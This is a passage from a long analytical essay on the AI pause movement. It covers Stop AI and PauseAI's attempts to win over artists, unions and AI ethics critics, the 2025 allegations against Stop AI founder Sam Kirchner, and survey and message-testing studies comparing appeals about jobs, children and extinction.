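Kaufmyn is also a newcomer who fully joined. She met Kirchner and Reichstadter at a pro-Palestinian protest, started going to Stop AI's meetings and later became one of its leaders. She told Morgan that she saw the campaign as a way to oppose the corporations that run the world. She is only one person, but she risked jail for a group that demands a permanent ban on AGI, which is much stronger evidence of commitment than attending a march.

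### Artists and workers on their own

The pause groups seem to have played no part in the largest artists' protest of 2024. On 22 October, the day after Stop AI's blockade, Fortune's *AI sparks backlash from ABBA, Radiohead, and The Cure* (2024) reported that musicians, actors and authors had signed a statement against the use of their work to train AI. By 25 October more than 30,000 people had signed, according to the Authors Guild (2024), one of many organisations collecting signatures.

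The one-sentence statement calls the unlicensed use of creative works for training generative AI "a major, unjust threat" to the livelihoods of their creators and says it "must not be permitted". Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive, organised the statement. The Independent's *British stars join generative AI protest against ‘unlicensed use’ of works* lists SAG-AFTRA, HarperCollins and the three largest record companies among the organisations that signed. Neither the Guild nor The Independent mentions PauseAI or Stop AI, although individual members of either group may have signed.

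The statement objected only to unlicensed use, so it was not a call for a pause. A company that paid to license all its training data would satisfy it and could still train a model of any size. The signatories shared Elmore's concern about consent, and SAG-AFTRA's signature is consistent with her claim that some of its members had joined PauseAI US. But the union signed as an organisation, in support of licensing, while the members she described had joined PauseAI as individuals.

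Labour activists were also protesting separately. Local News Matters' *Outside purported home of OpenAI's CEO, protesters decry AI risks, urge regulations* (2024) describes a demonstration by five people in July 2024 outside a San Francisco house linked to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Steve Zeltzer, a labour journalist, said that training AI on other people's work could amount to theft and that companies should pay to use that work. He wanted companies to publish research on how a new system would affect workers before releasing it, and he called for protection for anyone who lost a job. Edward Escobar of the Alliance for Independent Workers suggested turning technology companies into worker-owned cooperatives.

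The five complained about lost jobs, copied work and a lack of accountability, and Elmore said a pause would address all three. They wanted to change who profits from AI and who is accountable for it, and a pause would settle neither question. None of the demands in the report was for a halt to training.

### The copyright lobbyists and the neo-Luddites

In November 2024 someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for criticisms of PauseAI. One commenter objected that many people in PauseAI were trying to unite every opponent of AI, including neo-Luddites, environmentalists, AI ethicists concerned with social justice, and copyright lobbyists. Because there are so many possible AI policies, the commenter argued, such a coalition would probably end up campaigning for ones that had little to do with existential risk, such as restrictions on image generators.

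The commenter thought some of those policies could make matters worse. Large AI companies were already negotiating licences with large copyright owners, and Adobe had built its own image generator. Strict copyright rules would therefore harm the biggest companies less than independent researchers such as EleutherAI, who depend on open datasets. Barnett had made a similar argument in 2022, but by late 2024 the commenter could point to real deals.

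A PauseAI supporter answered that the coalition's focus was on pausing AI, "which will help all anti-AI causes". The commenter replied that halting the largest language models would do almost nothing for people with other worries, and that halting art generators would do almost nothing about extinction. That is nearly correct for the illustrator but wrong for the claims handler, because a pause would stop the model that would replace him. The commenter's examples were mostly about art and copyright, where Elmore's argument is weakest.

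Another reader had met the leader of an Australian voice actors' association and found they agreed on many topics, including the need for an AI safety institute. This is a better sign than a shared dislike of AI companies, because an institute would address the risks the safety camp cares about. But this was one conversation, and the reader did not mention agreeing on a pause.

In the most careful reply, a reader granted that allies could water down PauseAI's message, but asked whether people who worried about extinction had enough influence to win alone. If they were so weak that allies would dominate any coalition, the reader argued, they were probably also too weak to beat the AI companies without one. The reader also noted that most artists and unions would not be interested in the alternatives other critics preferred, such as registries of AI models and compulsory safety testing, but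 might want a pause.

One critic thought PauseAI had not broadened enough. By the critic's estimate, only a dozen or so people were coming to its protests, because the public doesn't feel threatened by extinction the way it does by plagiarism or job loss. The critic argued that to build a movement of any size, PauseAI would have to put extinction "on the backburner" and attack AI more generally. The critic expected this to align the group with the political left and make enemies in the AI companies, and thought it should either accept that or give up protesting. Elmore's plan was meant to avoid this choice by asking people to agree only on the pause, whatever their reasons.

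The same critic also blamed PauseAI for an "abysmal" press release that was actually Stop AI's, the one with the 99% figure. Another reader pointed out the mistake and suggested that the two groups were separate. Someone else compared their team pages and agreed. Only Reichstadter was on both, as a protester for Stop AI and a volunteer for PauseAI.

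## 2025: Stop AI's appeal to workers and its reception among AI ethics critics

In October 2024 a reader warned Stop AI that its press release mentioned present harms too far down for anyone to take them seriously. In July 2025 the group opened a protest notice with lost jobs, and by September its flyers also covered climate and data taken without permission. Stop AI had already raised most of these complaints in its standing programme, an undated document that it probably wrote in early 2025, which listed many present harms and proposed drastic remedies for them.

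### What the programme offered workers

In the programme, Stop AI called on governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI, destroy every existing model at least as capable as GPT-4 and permanently ban new ones. Separately, to address current harms, it proposed that governments ban an AI tool from any part of a profession's work if most people in the profession voted for the ban to protect their jobs. Stop AI hoped every profession would unionise so it could hold such votes. Governments would also outlaw AI-generated pictures, video, audio and text, and destroy existing examples. The group's reasons included deepfakes, scams and the copying of work by writers, actors and artists. It also opposed using AI for mass surveillance, or in fields where biased training data made the technology do more harm than good, as when an insurer wrongly refuses someone's claim because of race or age.

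The illustrator from the earlier example would gain far more from Stop AI's proposal than from PauseAI's halt, which leaves today's image generator on sale. Stop AI would take the generator off the market, and some of her old clients would probably come back. The claims handler and his colleagues would be safe from a more powerful model and could also vote to keep out software that already exists.

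A union would still have had good reasons not to sign. Taken literally, the ban on generated text and audio would cover machine translation and many of the synthetic voices that read screens aloud to blind people. Stop AI also wanted to lower the legal limit on training from 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to 10¹², a ten-trillionfold reduction. It compared the lower figure to the power of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, but Watson's power is measured in operations per second, while the limit applies to the total number of operations used in training. An ordinary laptop can perform 10¹² operations in seconds, so the limit would catch nearly every modern neural network, including the cancer-detecting software that PauseAI wanted to keep legal. Stop AI acknowledged that removing such systems too quickly could make infrastructure collapse, but considered that better than human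 extinction.

To win all this, Stop AI planned to bring 3.5% of Americans, or about 12 million people, into peaceful protest. It took the figure from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns to overthrow governments, which is a different task from banning a technology. Stop AI thought the target was realistic because 63% of Americans had told pollsters in 2023 that regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. Ellen had been more cautious in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, where he expected that most Americans did not yet feel strongly about the matter and noted that clicking an answer in a poll does not commit anyone to anything.

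### From extinction to jobs

Stop AI's protests were tiny compared with that target. An undated event page for a protest at OpenAI's San Francisco office listed 23 people as registered. Stop AI based its argument there entirely on the risk of extinction and didn't mention jobs. It cited a survey in which AI researchers put the risk from AGI at 19%, and estimates of 50% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

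Extinction was also the main theme when Stop AI returned to OpenAI one Saturday in February 2025. At least six people planned to risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, and police arrested three. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that some at the protest also called for further investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji. Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, had accused the company in a New York Times article of breaking copyright law. He died in his San Francisco apartment in November 2024, a month after the article appeared, and the medical examiner ruled it a suicide. His parents were suing the city and county in connection with his death.

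Balaji's accusation linked the protest to artists' and writers' complaints, but someone could support the calls for an inquiry into his death without wanting a ban on AGI. The protesters' demands of OpenAI and the government were to close the company and ban AGI permanently, and did not concern copyright.

Stop AI (2025) gave jobs more space in its announcement of an April protest. The headline was "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!", but the group warned of "mass job loss and ultimately human extinction". Its closing paragraph was about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed as an answer to automation. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Stop AI argued that if the company succeeds in building it, most people will lose their wages and depend on whatever Altman shares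 with them. It predicted that he would keep the money and that people would starve.

A worker could follow the first half of this argument without any view on superintelligence, because it relies on what OpenAI says it is trying to build. The second half is weaker because Stop AI assumed that Altman would control the payments. A government could instead tax AI companies and pay the income itself, and someone who trusted it to do that might prefer the tax to a ban.

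For a protest on July 25, Stop AI (2025) reused its April release almost word for word, including the headline about dying, but dropped the paragraph on basic income. In its public notice for the same protest, it wrote that OpenAI was threatening "our jobs, our lives, and our loved ones' lives". Reporters were still getting the extinction message, while potential recruits read about their jobs first. The group also held weekly meetings in a San Francisco sports bar and a Berkeley pub, which people worried about work could attend without risking arrest.

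In August, Stop AI's notice was about mass unemployment and a transfer of wealth. The following month it had flyers for The AI Conference (2025), an industry event at Pier 48 in San Francisco on 17 and 18 September. The flyers covered jobs, the taking of data, climate and extinction, which gave passers-by three reasons to stop and talk that did not require believing AI could kill everyone.

Stop AI gave more reasons in its July notice, but its demand did not change. The notice ended with the same sentence as the event page that had dealt only with extinction. That sentence called on the American government to shut down OpenAI, close any other company building AGI and permanently ban AGI development. The demand did not include retraining or copyright licences.

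Stop AI left AGI out of its stated goal once, in a November 2025 statement that described the goal as a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence. This matters to workers because AGI could take most office jobs without being superintelligent, and a ban on superintelligence alone would leave it legal. The omission was probably careless, since Morgan found in February 2026 that the group wanted to ban both.

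It is hard to tell whether the new emphasis attracted anyone. Stop AI's April and July releases came out before the protests, so they contain no attendance figures, and the 23 registrations don't show how many people came. Even a reliable count would not show how many came because of their jobs. PauseAI drew about 60 people that summer when it protested against Google DeepMind over the company's safety commitments.

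### Why Émile Torres backed a ban

Stop AI won over one prominent critic of AI safety, Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies ideas about human extinction. According to Transformer, Torres appeared on the first episode of Stop AI's podcast, posted a photo in a "Stop AI" T-shirt and for a time displayed the stop-sign emoji that many of the group's supporters use.

Torres once belonged to the effective altruist and longtermist communities. Longtermists give great weight to the effects of present choices on the far future, including whether humanity survives. Torres later turned against both movements and, according to Wikipedia's *Émile P. Torres*, coined the label TESCREAL with Timnit Gebru, one of the four researchers who had responded to the pause letter in 2023. The letters stand for seven philosophies that Torres and Gebru consider related, including transhumanism (the hope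 of using technology to move beyond human limits), effective altruism and longtermism.

Torres backed Stop AI despite its chants about everyone dying. Torres objects mainly to what some leading figures in AI safety ultimately hope to build. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig in October 2025, Torres accused Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence would kill everyone, of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their concern about safety. Stop AI probably appealed to Torres more than PauseAI did because a permanent ban on AGI would close off the main route to a transhumanist future, while a pause that ends once AI is safe would leave it open. That explanation fits Hastings-Woodhouse's description of Torres's position in *Émile P. Torres and I discuss where we agree and disagree*, a podcast episode about why Torres opposes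 both the "doomers" and those who want to speed AI up.

Stop AI's confrontational behaviour probably also helped its reception among AI ethics critics. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic. In April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who himself warns about AI's dangers. Stop AI also criticised Yudkowsky online. Some ethics researchers suspected that talk of extinction served as advertising for AI companies, but it would have been hard to suspect this of people who insulted an Anthropic trustee and demanded OpenAI's closure. The same behaviour offended safety researchers who might otherwise have supported a ban.

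Torres also shared Stop AI's interest in jobs as a cause that might rouse the public. In February 2025, two months before Stop AI's release on basic income, Case Western Reserve University's *Inamori Center's Émile Torres warns about tech billionaires' ideologies* (2025) quoted Torres as suggesting that mass unemployment, or another disaster caused by technology companies, might finally make people push back.

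Torres had argued for a moratorium on AI development years earlier, while breaking with their former allies, so the job slogans did not change Torres's position. Torres's support for Stop AI is good evidence that someone can reject the AI safety movement and still want AGI banned, but poor evidence that citing more harms wins over people who did not already want a ban. Gebru, who shares much of Torres's analysis, does not appear to have backed Stop AI.

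### AlgorithmWatch and the case for accountability now

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation based in Berlin, was closer than Torres to the ethics institutes that a pause coalition would need. It investigates issues such as algorithmic discrimination, the spread of data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI. In September 2025, the month of Stop AI's four-part flyers, it explained why it does not organise its work around AGI.

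Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, wrote that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously. They objected to making AGI the sole focus, and above all to the reasoning behind it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and that a trillion people would otherwise live in the future (both numbers are invented). The expected loss is then ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. By this reasoning, the risk of extinction outweighs any present injustice, however uncertain the 1% is. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp pointed out that such probabilities come from experts' personal judgements about something unprecedented, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by repeated trials.

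They also thought this reasoning suited the companies, because profits would continue if AI stayed controllable and would no longer matter to anyone if it didn't. Either way, a company could fund research on extinction without changing its business, and might escape scrutiny for the harm it does now. They criticised treating AGI as inevitable rather than as one outcome among others that a society may choose to promote or avoid.

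Two of these objections do not apply to Stop AI. It wanted governments to reject AGI, so it did not treat the technology as inevitable, and its main demand would have put OpenAI out of business. It also wrote about the lives of people its members loved, so its argument did not depend on a trillion future people.

The objection to false precision does apply to Stop AI, which filled its notices with experts' percentages and relied on remarks by Altman and others for its claim that AGI might arrive in 2025. Its programme also clearly lets one risk override everything else, since it accepts the collapse of infrastructure in order to avoid extinction. Hospital patients who depend on that infrastructure would be among the people AlgorithmWatch wants to protect.

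Loi and colleagues wanted institutions that could hold companies to account for the systems they already sell. They proposed assessing how each system affects fundamental rights, with the people affected taking part, and continuing to investigate particular cases. Before regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, for example, AlgorithmWatch had found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation failed to recognise and protect regional candidates. A ban on AGI would not fix those chatbots, and Stop AI's wider programme would abolish them, which goes well beyond what AlgorithmWatch asked for.

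The paper does not discuss Stop AI, but its argument makes an alliance look unlikely. Loi and his co-authors believed that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory inform each other, but that genuine dialogue was impossible as long as one side's method of calculation was bound to put extinction first. Adding jobs and climate to a flyer would not satisfy them if the risk of extinction still determined the campaign's demands.

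No ethics institute or union appears to have endorsed Stop AI in 2025, though unions did protest about AI. That June, a Belgian animation workers' union led a demonstration at the Annecy animation festival in France against the spread of generative AI in entertainment. More than 20 other European unions supported it. Voice actors in Mexico City marched for a law requiring consent and royalties for cloned voices, which would not have stopped companies from building AGI.

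### The quarrel and the alleged threats of November

Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's two founders, left in August 2025 amid internal disputes. Goldman reports that the group later said it had removed him. On 1 September he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, taking only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. He called on the company to repair harm it had already done, but his sign was about stopping the race to artificial general intelligence.

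That autumn the members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk about more than extinction. He told The Daily Californian that he felt obliged to warn people but thought those who became too frightened "just kind of shut down". Wynd Kaufmyn, another organiser, later described the new approach to Morgan as a big tent for people concerned about autonomous weapons, surveillance, resource use and job loss as well as extinction. But in November, after an investigator had served Altman with a subpoena on stage, Stop AI still promoted its coming trial as the first time a jury would hear about "the extinction threat that AI poses to humanity".

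Sam Kirchner, the other founder, apparently thought Hall was abandoning the group's radical message, and he stormed out of a planning meeting in November. He had campaigned in 2024 on the loss of work and meaning, so he probably objected more to softening the warning of extinction than to mentioning jobs.

According to Hall, Kirchner came back, asked for access to the group's money and hit him several times in the head when Hall refused. Hall also alleged that Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI said Kirchner accepted responsibility the same day. It expelled him, and on 21 November members found his home unlocked and empty. They warned the police and the AI companies that he might be a danger to himself or others.

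OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors that day. Callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people, but Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. Accounts of the alleged assault also differ. Transformer wrote that Hall had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons, while Stop AI's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, said only that Hall feared Kirchner might obtain a weapon. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. Friends said he had been under great strain and was consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister.

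Stop AI disavowed his actions, and Torres denounced them too. Earlier in 2025, Torres had warned that people who believed in existential risk might start talking about using force, and had mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. The allegations concerned a founder of Stop AI, which Torres had supported. By the end of November, Torres's online name no longer included the stop-sign emoji, though Transformer does not report when or why Torres removed it.

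Stop AI had no backing from unions or ethics institutes before the allegations, but the allegations gave any cautious organisation a new reason to avoid associating with the group. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Stop AI had ended its statement about a possible danger to OpenAI's staff with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

Ellen, now an adviser to Stop AI, asked people on X to look for Kirchner and to stop claiming that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Stop AI held its last public event of the year, a vigil, outside San Francisco City Hall instead of at an AI company. Its members still warned of extinction, but they also prayed for the safety of AI companies' employees. Members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion began mentoring Stop AI on how activists can look after one another.

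## What message tests found about jobs, children and extinction

Stop AI put jobs first in its July 2025 notice but had no way to tell whether this brought more people to its protests. By then, researchers and campaigners had begun testing messages about AI on large survey samples.

A message can make people more concerned about AI, get them to sign a petition or share a post, bring them to a march, or persuade them to support a pause. These effects are easy to confuse. PauseAI needs people to support a pause, but concern is far easier to measure in a survey.

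### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

In their 2023 reply to the pause letter, Gebru and her co-authors complained that talk of imagined digital minds drowned out practical recommendations. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of that complaint in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, published in PNAS in April 2025. They ran three preregistered online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

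The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss. People were already much more concerned about the immediate harms than about the catastrophic ones.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI, responded that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He pointed out that the experiments dealt with individual opinions, and that talk of extinction might still distract the coalitions that lobby for laws, though he didn't think it had. He said the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

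The main result suggests that PauseAI can talk about extinction without making an illustrator care less about her drawings being copied. It doesn't show whether people who hear mostly about jobs stay as concerned about extinction, and that question matters more to a group that has just moved jobs to the top of its flyer.

### The test that jobs and children won

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, asking which ones would do most to get them to act, such as by signing a petition or writing to a politician. The four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had little reason to want that message to do badly.

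The survey, run on 20 and 21 October 2025, tested three messages of similar length on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The answers were weighted by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

The test used maximum difference scaling, in which people choose between messages instead of rating each one. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Respondents answered 15,945 questions in all, and each message appeared about 3,540 times. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide the result by the number of times it appeared. A score of zero means people picked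 it as most and least compelling equally often.

A message's score is the number of times people picked it as the best of four, minus the number of times they picked it as the worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. In an invented example, a jobs message that appears 3,540 times and gets 1,240 best picks and 640 worst picks scores about +0.17. An extinction message that appears just as often but gets 600 best picks and 1,310 worst picks scores about −0.20. If everyone picked at random, each message would get about 885 of each and score about zero. A theme's score is the average of its three messages' scores.

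In this example, people still chose the extinction message as the best of four 17% of the times it appeared. Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores have to balance out. Some messages must therefore score above zero and others below it, whether all 18 would move people to act or none would. The test can rank messages, but it can't show that reading any of them made people more willing to act.

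In the actual results, jobs scored highest and children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst more often than as best, and existential risk came last. The mental health theme's average was zero without one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real. Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly written one could change the result, and better writing might also have raised the score for existential risk. Scores for the messages about children varied least, which suggests that their success depended less on wording.

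The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People over 65 responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs, although few of them were probably worried about losing their own jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction did poorly. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers they have never experienced. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly on messages about AI. Avoidance of death is the least convincing, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death and still did better. The lack of personal experience fits the results more closely.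 The researchers say the 1983 television film *The Day After* could alarm people about nuclear war because millions of viewers remembered bombed cities.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* supports the same conclusion. Its most compelling story was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That was also the only story set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. A hypothetical catastrophe can apparently hold people's attention if the story is about a particular victim.

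People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about their jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw the threat as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Stop AI's flyer could therefore persuade a claims handler that his job is in danger but lead him to take an evening course instead of political action.

### Why the biggest worry may not move people

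In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. But when people named important problems without prompting, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

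Although extinction scored low, Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls, including Seismic's own, were concerned about losing control of AI, roughly as many as worried about jobs. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum later gave Seismic's figure as 36%, down from 67% two years earlier. The two accounts may rely on different questions, so the supposed collapse in concern needs more evidence.

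ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports polling in which 57% of the British public expect AI to lead to widespread unemployment, though many of them may still do nothing about it.

In a randomised trial in March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored highest on the lab's index, at 100. Job loss scored 58, relationship harms 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the highest result to 100 and scaled the others to match, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act.

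Extinction came last in both countries, under different methods, and this is the firmest result in the research. The evidence for jobs is weaker. Jobs came first in the United States against five other themes, which didn't include the environment, but did only moderately well in Britain, where the environment was on the list. The British trial had no separate category for children, although its researchers noticed anger about child safety in written answers given during a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which had produced sexualised images of real people. The American test did not include copied art as a theme, even though the pause groups had been courting artists since 2024.

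According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a newsletter that tracks opposition to AI, inferred that these weapons were the most likely to cause protests and social movements. But environmental harms ranked highest on the lab's index of willingness to act. This may be because people don't know what they could do about autonomous weapons, even if they find them frightening, whereas they can attend a council meeting about a planned data centre.

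More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, though these people had just read about AI and had the petition in front of them. The total covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show how many signed because of jobs. And the petition asked for regulation, which someone can support while opposing a pause.

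It isn't clear who paid for the trial. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, the lab's director, Sam Nadel, asked for $52,750 to test messages in Britain and the United States and to study earlier movements against technologies. Fifteen days before its December 2025 deadline, the proposal had raised nothing on the site. The lab's funders over the previous year included the craigslist Charitable Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund.

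The lab later found, in a trial about the right to protest, that a message can make people say they are more willing to act without leading them to act. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, gave about 3,500 British adults either one of five texts on the subject or an unrelated control text. Three of the five texts made people say they were more willing to act. Only the text about successful protests changed what people did, raising the share who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting an MP by two percentage points. If the lab divided people evenly, that is about 12 extra people in a group of 580. The result may not carry over to AI, but a pause group might gain as much from describing a campaign that worked as from choosing a different harm to warn about.

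None of these researchers tracked whether people went to a protest. Seismic came closest by asking people in its five-country survey about their habits and dividing them into 20 groups with similar attitudes. It singled out five groups because they worried more about AI and were readier than most people to take civic action. One of these, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", protest much more often than average and worry about their own jobs. Seismic estimates that there are 20.2 million of them across the five countries. They use AI eagerly, so many might join a march about jobs but object to a ban on the tools they use at work. Seismic chose them partly because they were already active, so their record of protesting doesn't show that a message about jobs would get them to protest.

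The forum writer who cited the 36% figure also compared PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew around 300 people, to a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less time than marching, so comparing the numbers doesn't show which cause moved people more. The petition's success in stopping the data centre is more informative.

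### Whether worry about jobs leads to a pause

People who fear for their jobs may want a pause, but they may also want a tax on AI companies, free retraining or a say in which software their employer buys. For *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), CSAIP, a group that works on economic policy for AI, tested 79 policies, including wage insurance, taxes on AI and a national investment fund. It found growing anxiety about lost jobs but no consensus on what to do about them.

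Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, come closest to showing how the prospect of losing jobs changes what people want from governments. They report on a spring 2024 survey that gave people in 11 countries different scenarios for AI at work. Demand for strict rules was highest when companies cut jobs without making any extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. The scenarios changed views across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters were as sensitive to them as anyone.

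This is encouraging for campaigners who want to reach beyond the left, but it also suggests that support based on jobs is conditional. If an AI company convinces people that it will create as many jobs as it destroys, some of them will probably stop asking for strict rules. The same promise would not reassure someone who fears extinction. The survey also asked about rules for AI in the workplace, and a government could adopt very strict ones while companies kept training larger models.

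Other polls covered support for a slowdown, which is closer to a pause. Gallup found in October 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. They accepted delay in return for safety rules but did not call for a halt. In Britain, Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation.

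| Study | Participants | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | About 10,800 people in the US and Britain | Concern |
| Seismic's survey | About 10,000 people in five countries | Concern, and how politically active people say they are |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Which messages people think would move them to act |
| Social Change Lab's AI trial | 3,467 British adults | Concern, willingness to act, and signatures on a petition for regulation |
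| Sacchi and Buzzelli | People in 11 countries | Support for strict rules on AI at work |

None of these results shows that people moved by a jobs message come to back a pause. Researchers could test this by giving people a text about jobs, children or extinction, or an unrelated one, and then asking whether they want governments to halt the training of more powerful systems. To reliably detect a rise in support from 50% to 55%, they would need roughly 1,600 people in each group, or about 6,400 in all, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. They could survey the same people again some months later to see whether those who said yes had changed their minds or joined anything.

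Child safety might be harder to connect to a pause than jobs. A parent worried about a chatbot that encourages self-harm wants the company to fix or withdraw a product her son can use today, and a pause would leave that chatbot running. The claims handler at least has a direct interest in preventing the next model. A message that does well in a survey may therefore attract people whose complaint a pause wouldn't address.

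### Which harm to mention first

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should begin with harms people already recognise and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also cover catastrophic risks. Lawmakers alarmed by a teenager's suicide might require chatbot companies to run safety tests before release, undergo independent audits and accept legal liability. Regulators could later use the same tests and audits to look for much more dangerous abilities. The researchers compared this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a lasting political cause, "the environment".

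The researchers supported the argument with data on Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter and the big safety statements and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. The researchers warned that searches are volatile and don't predict lasting activism. They accepted that a campaign about children could end with age limits on chatbots and change nothing else. Anton Leicht had argued against building a popular AI safety movement, and they agreed with him only about a movement focused narrowly on safety.

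The forum writer, a technology founder new to AI safety, took up their case in 2026 and argued that campaigners should not mention extinction first when they talk to the public. The founder's main precedent was Britain's Online Safety Act. After Molly Russell died, her father's campaign drew attention to how Instagram promoted harmful content, and Parliament eventually passed a law that covers far more than suicide. Britain has since decided to extend it to AI chatbots. This is good evidence that a law prompted by one harm can grow to cover others. But the Act regulates how companies run their platforms and doesn't stop them from building more powerful ones, so it is a better model for audits than for a pause.

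The argument for leading with extinction is that most people have not yet heard it. The low search figures that Trippenbach and colleagues cite are as consistent with this argument as with their own interpretation. The jobs message may have won their test because so many people were already worried about work, in which case it confirmed a belief and changed little. A message that ranks last could still change more minds if it is new to people. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did raise concern about catastrophe.

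Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. This is another reason to look at more than agreement. Someone who came to believe that AI might kill her family would presumably rank it above most other issues, but it is difficult to get her to believe that.

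ControlAI is a campaign group that warns about superintelligence. Its team of three used the argument about extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. The same argument may not work as well on flyers, because a politician in a private meeting can ask questions for half an hour, while a passer-by usually reads only a line or two.

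Social Change Lab's trial is the best evidence against leading with extinction. Participants spent time reading about extinction and were still less willing to act on it than on any other harm tested. A short text in a survey is a weak substitute for months of news coverage or a conversation with a friend, but street campaigners usually have even less time to make their case.

Campaigners can start with another issue and still mention extinction. The reader who criticised Stop AI's press release in 2024 objected to the order of its points. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that a warning about extinction further down wouldn't reduce a reader's concern about her job. A group could test whether readers get that far, and whether they then support a pause, by printing the same flyer in both orders.

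## Late 2025: the argument over building a broad movement

The message tests gave campaigners reasons to open with jobs or children. On 3 September 2025, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that people worried about catastrophic risk should not be building a popular movement, whatever its message. At the time, Yudkowsky and Soares were about to publish a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind had recently made national news in Britain.

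### Leicht's case

Leicht's argument has six premises:

1. Few people will join a movement because of extinction alone, so organisers will have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies.
2. Experts keep revising their views on which safety laws would help, because the technology keeps changing. A mass movement can't change its demands that often without splitting.
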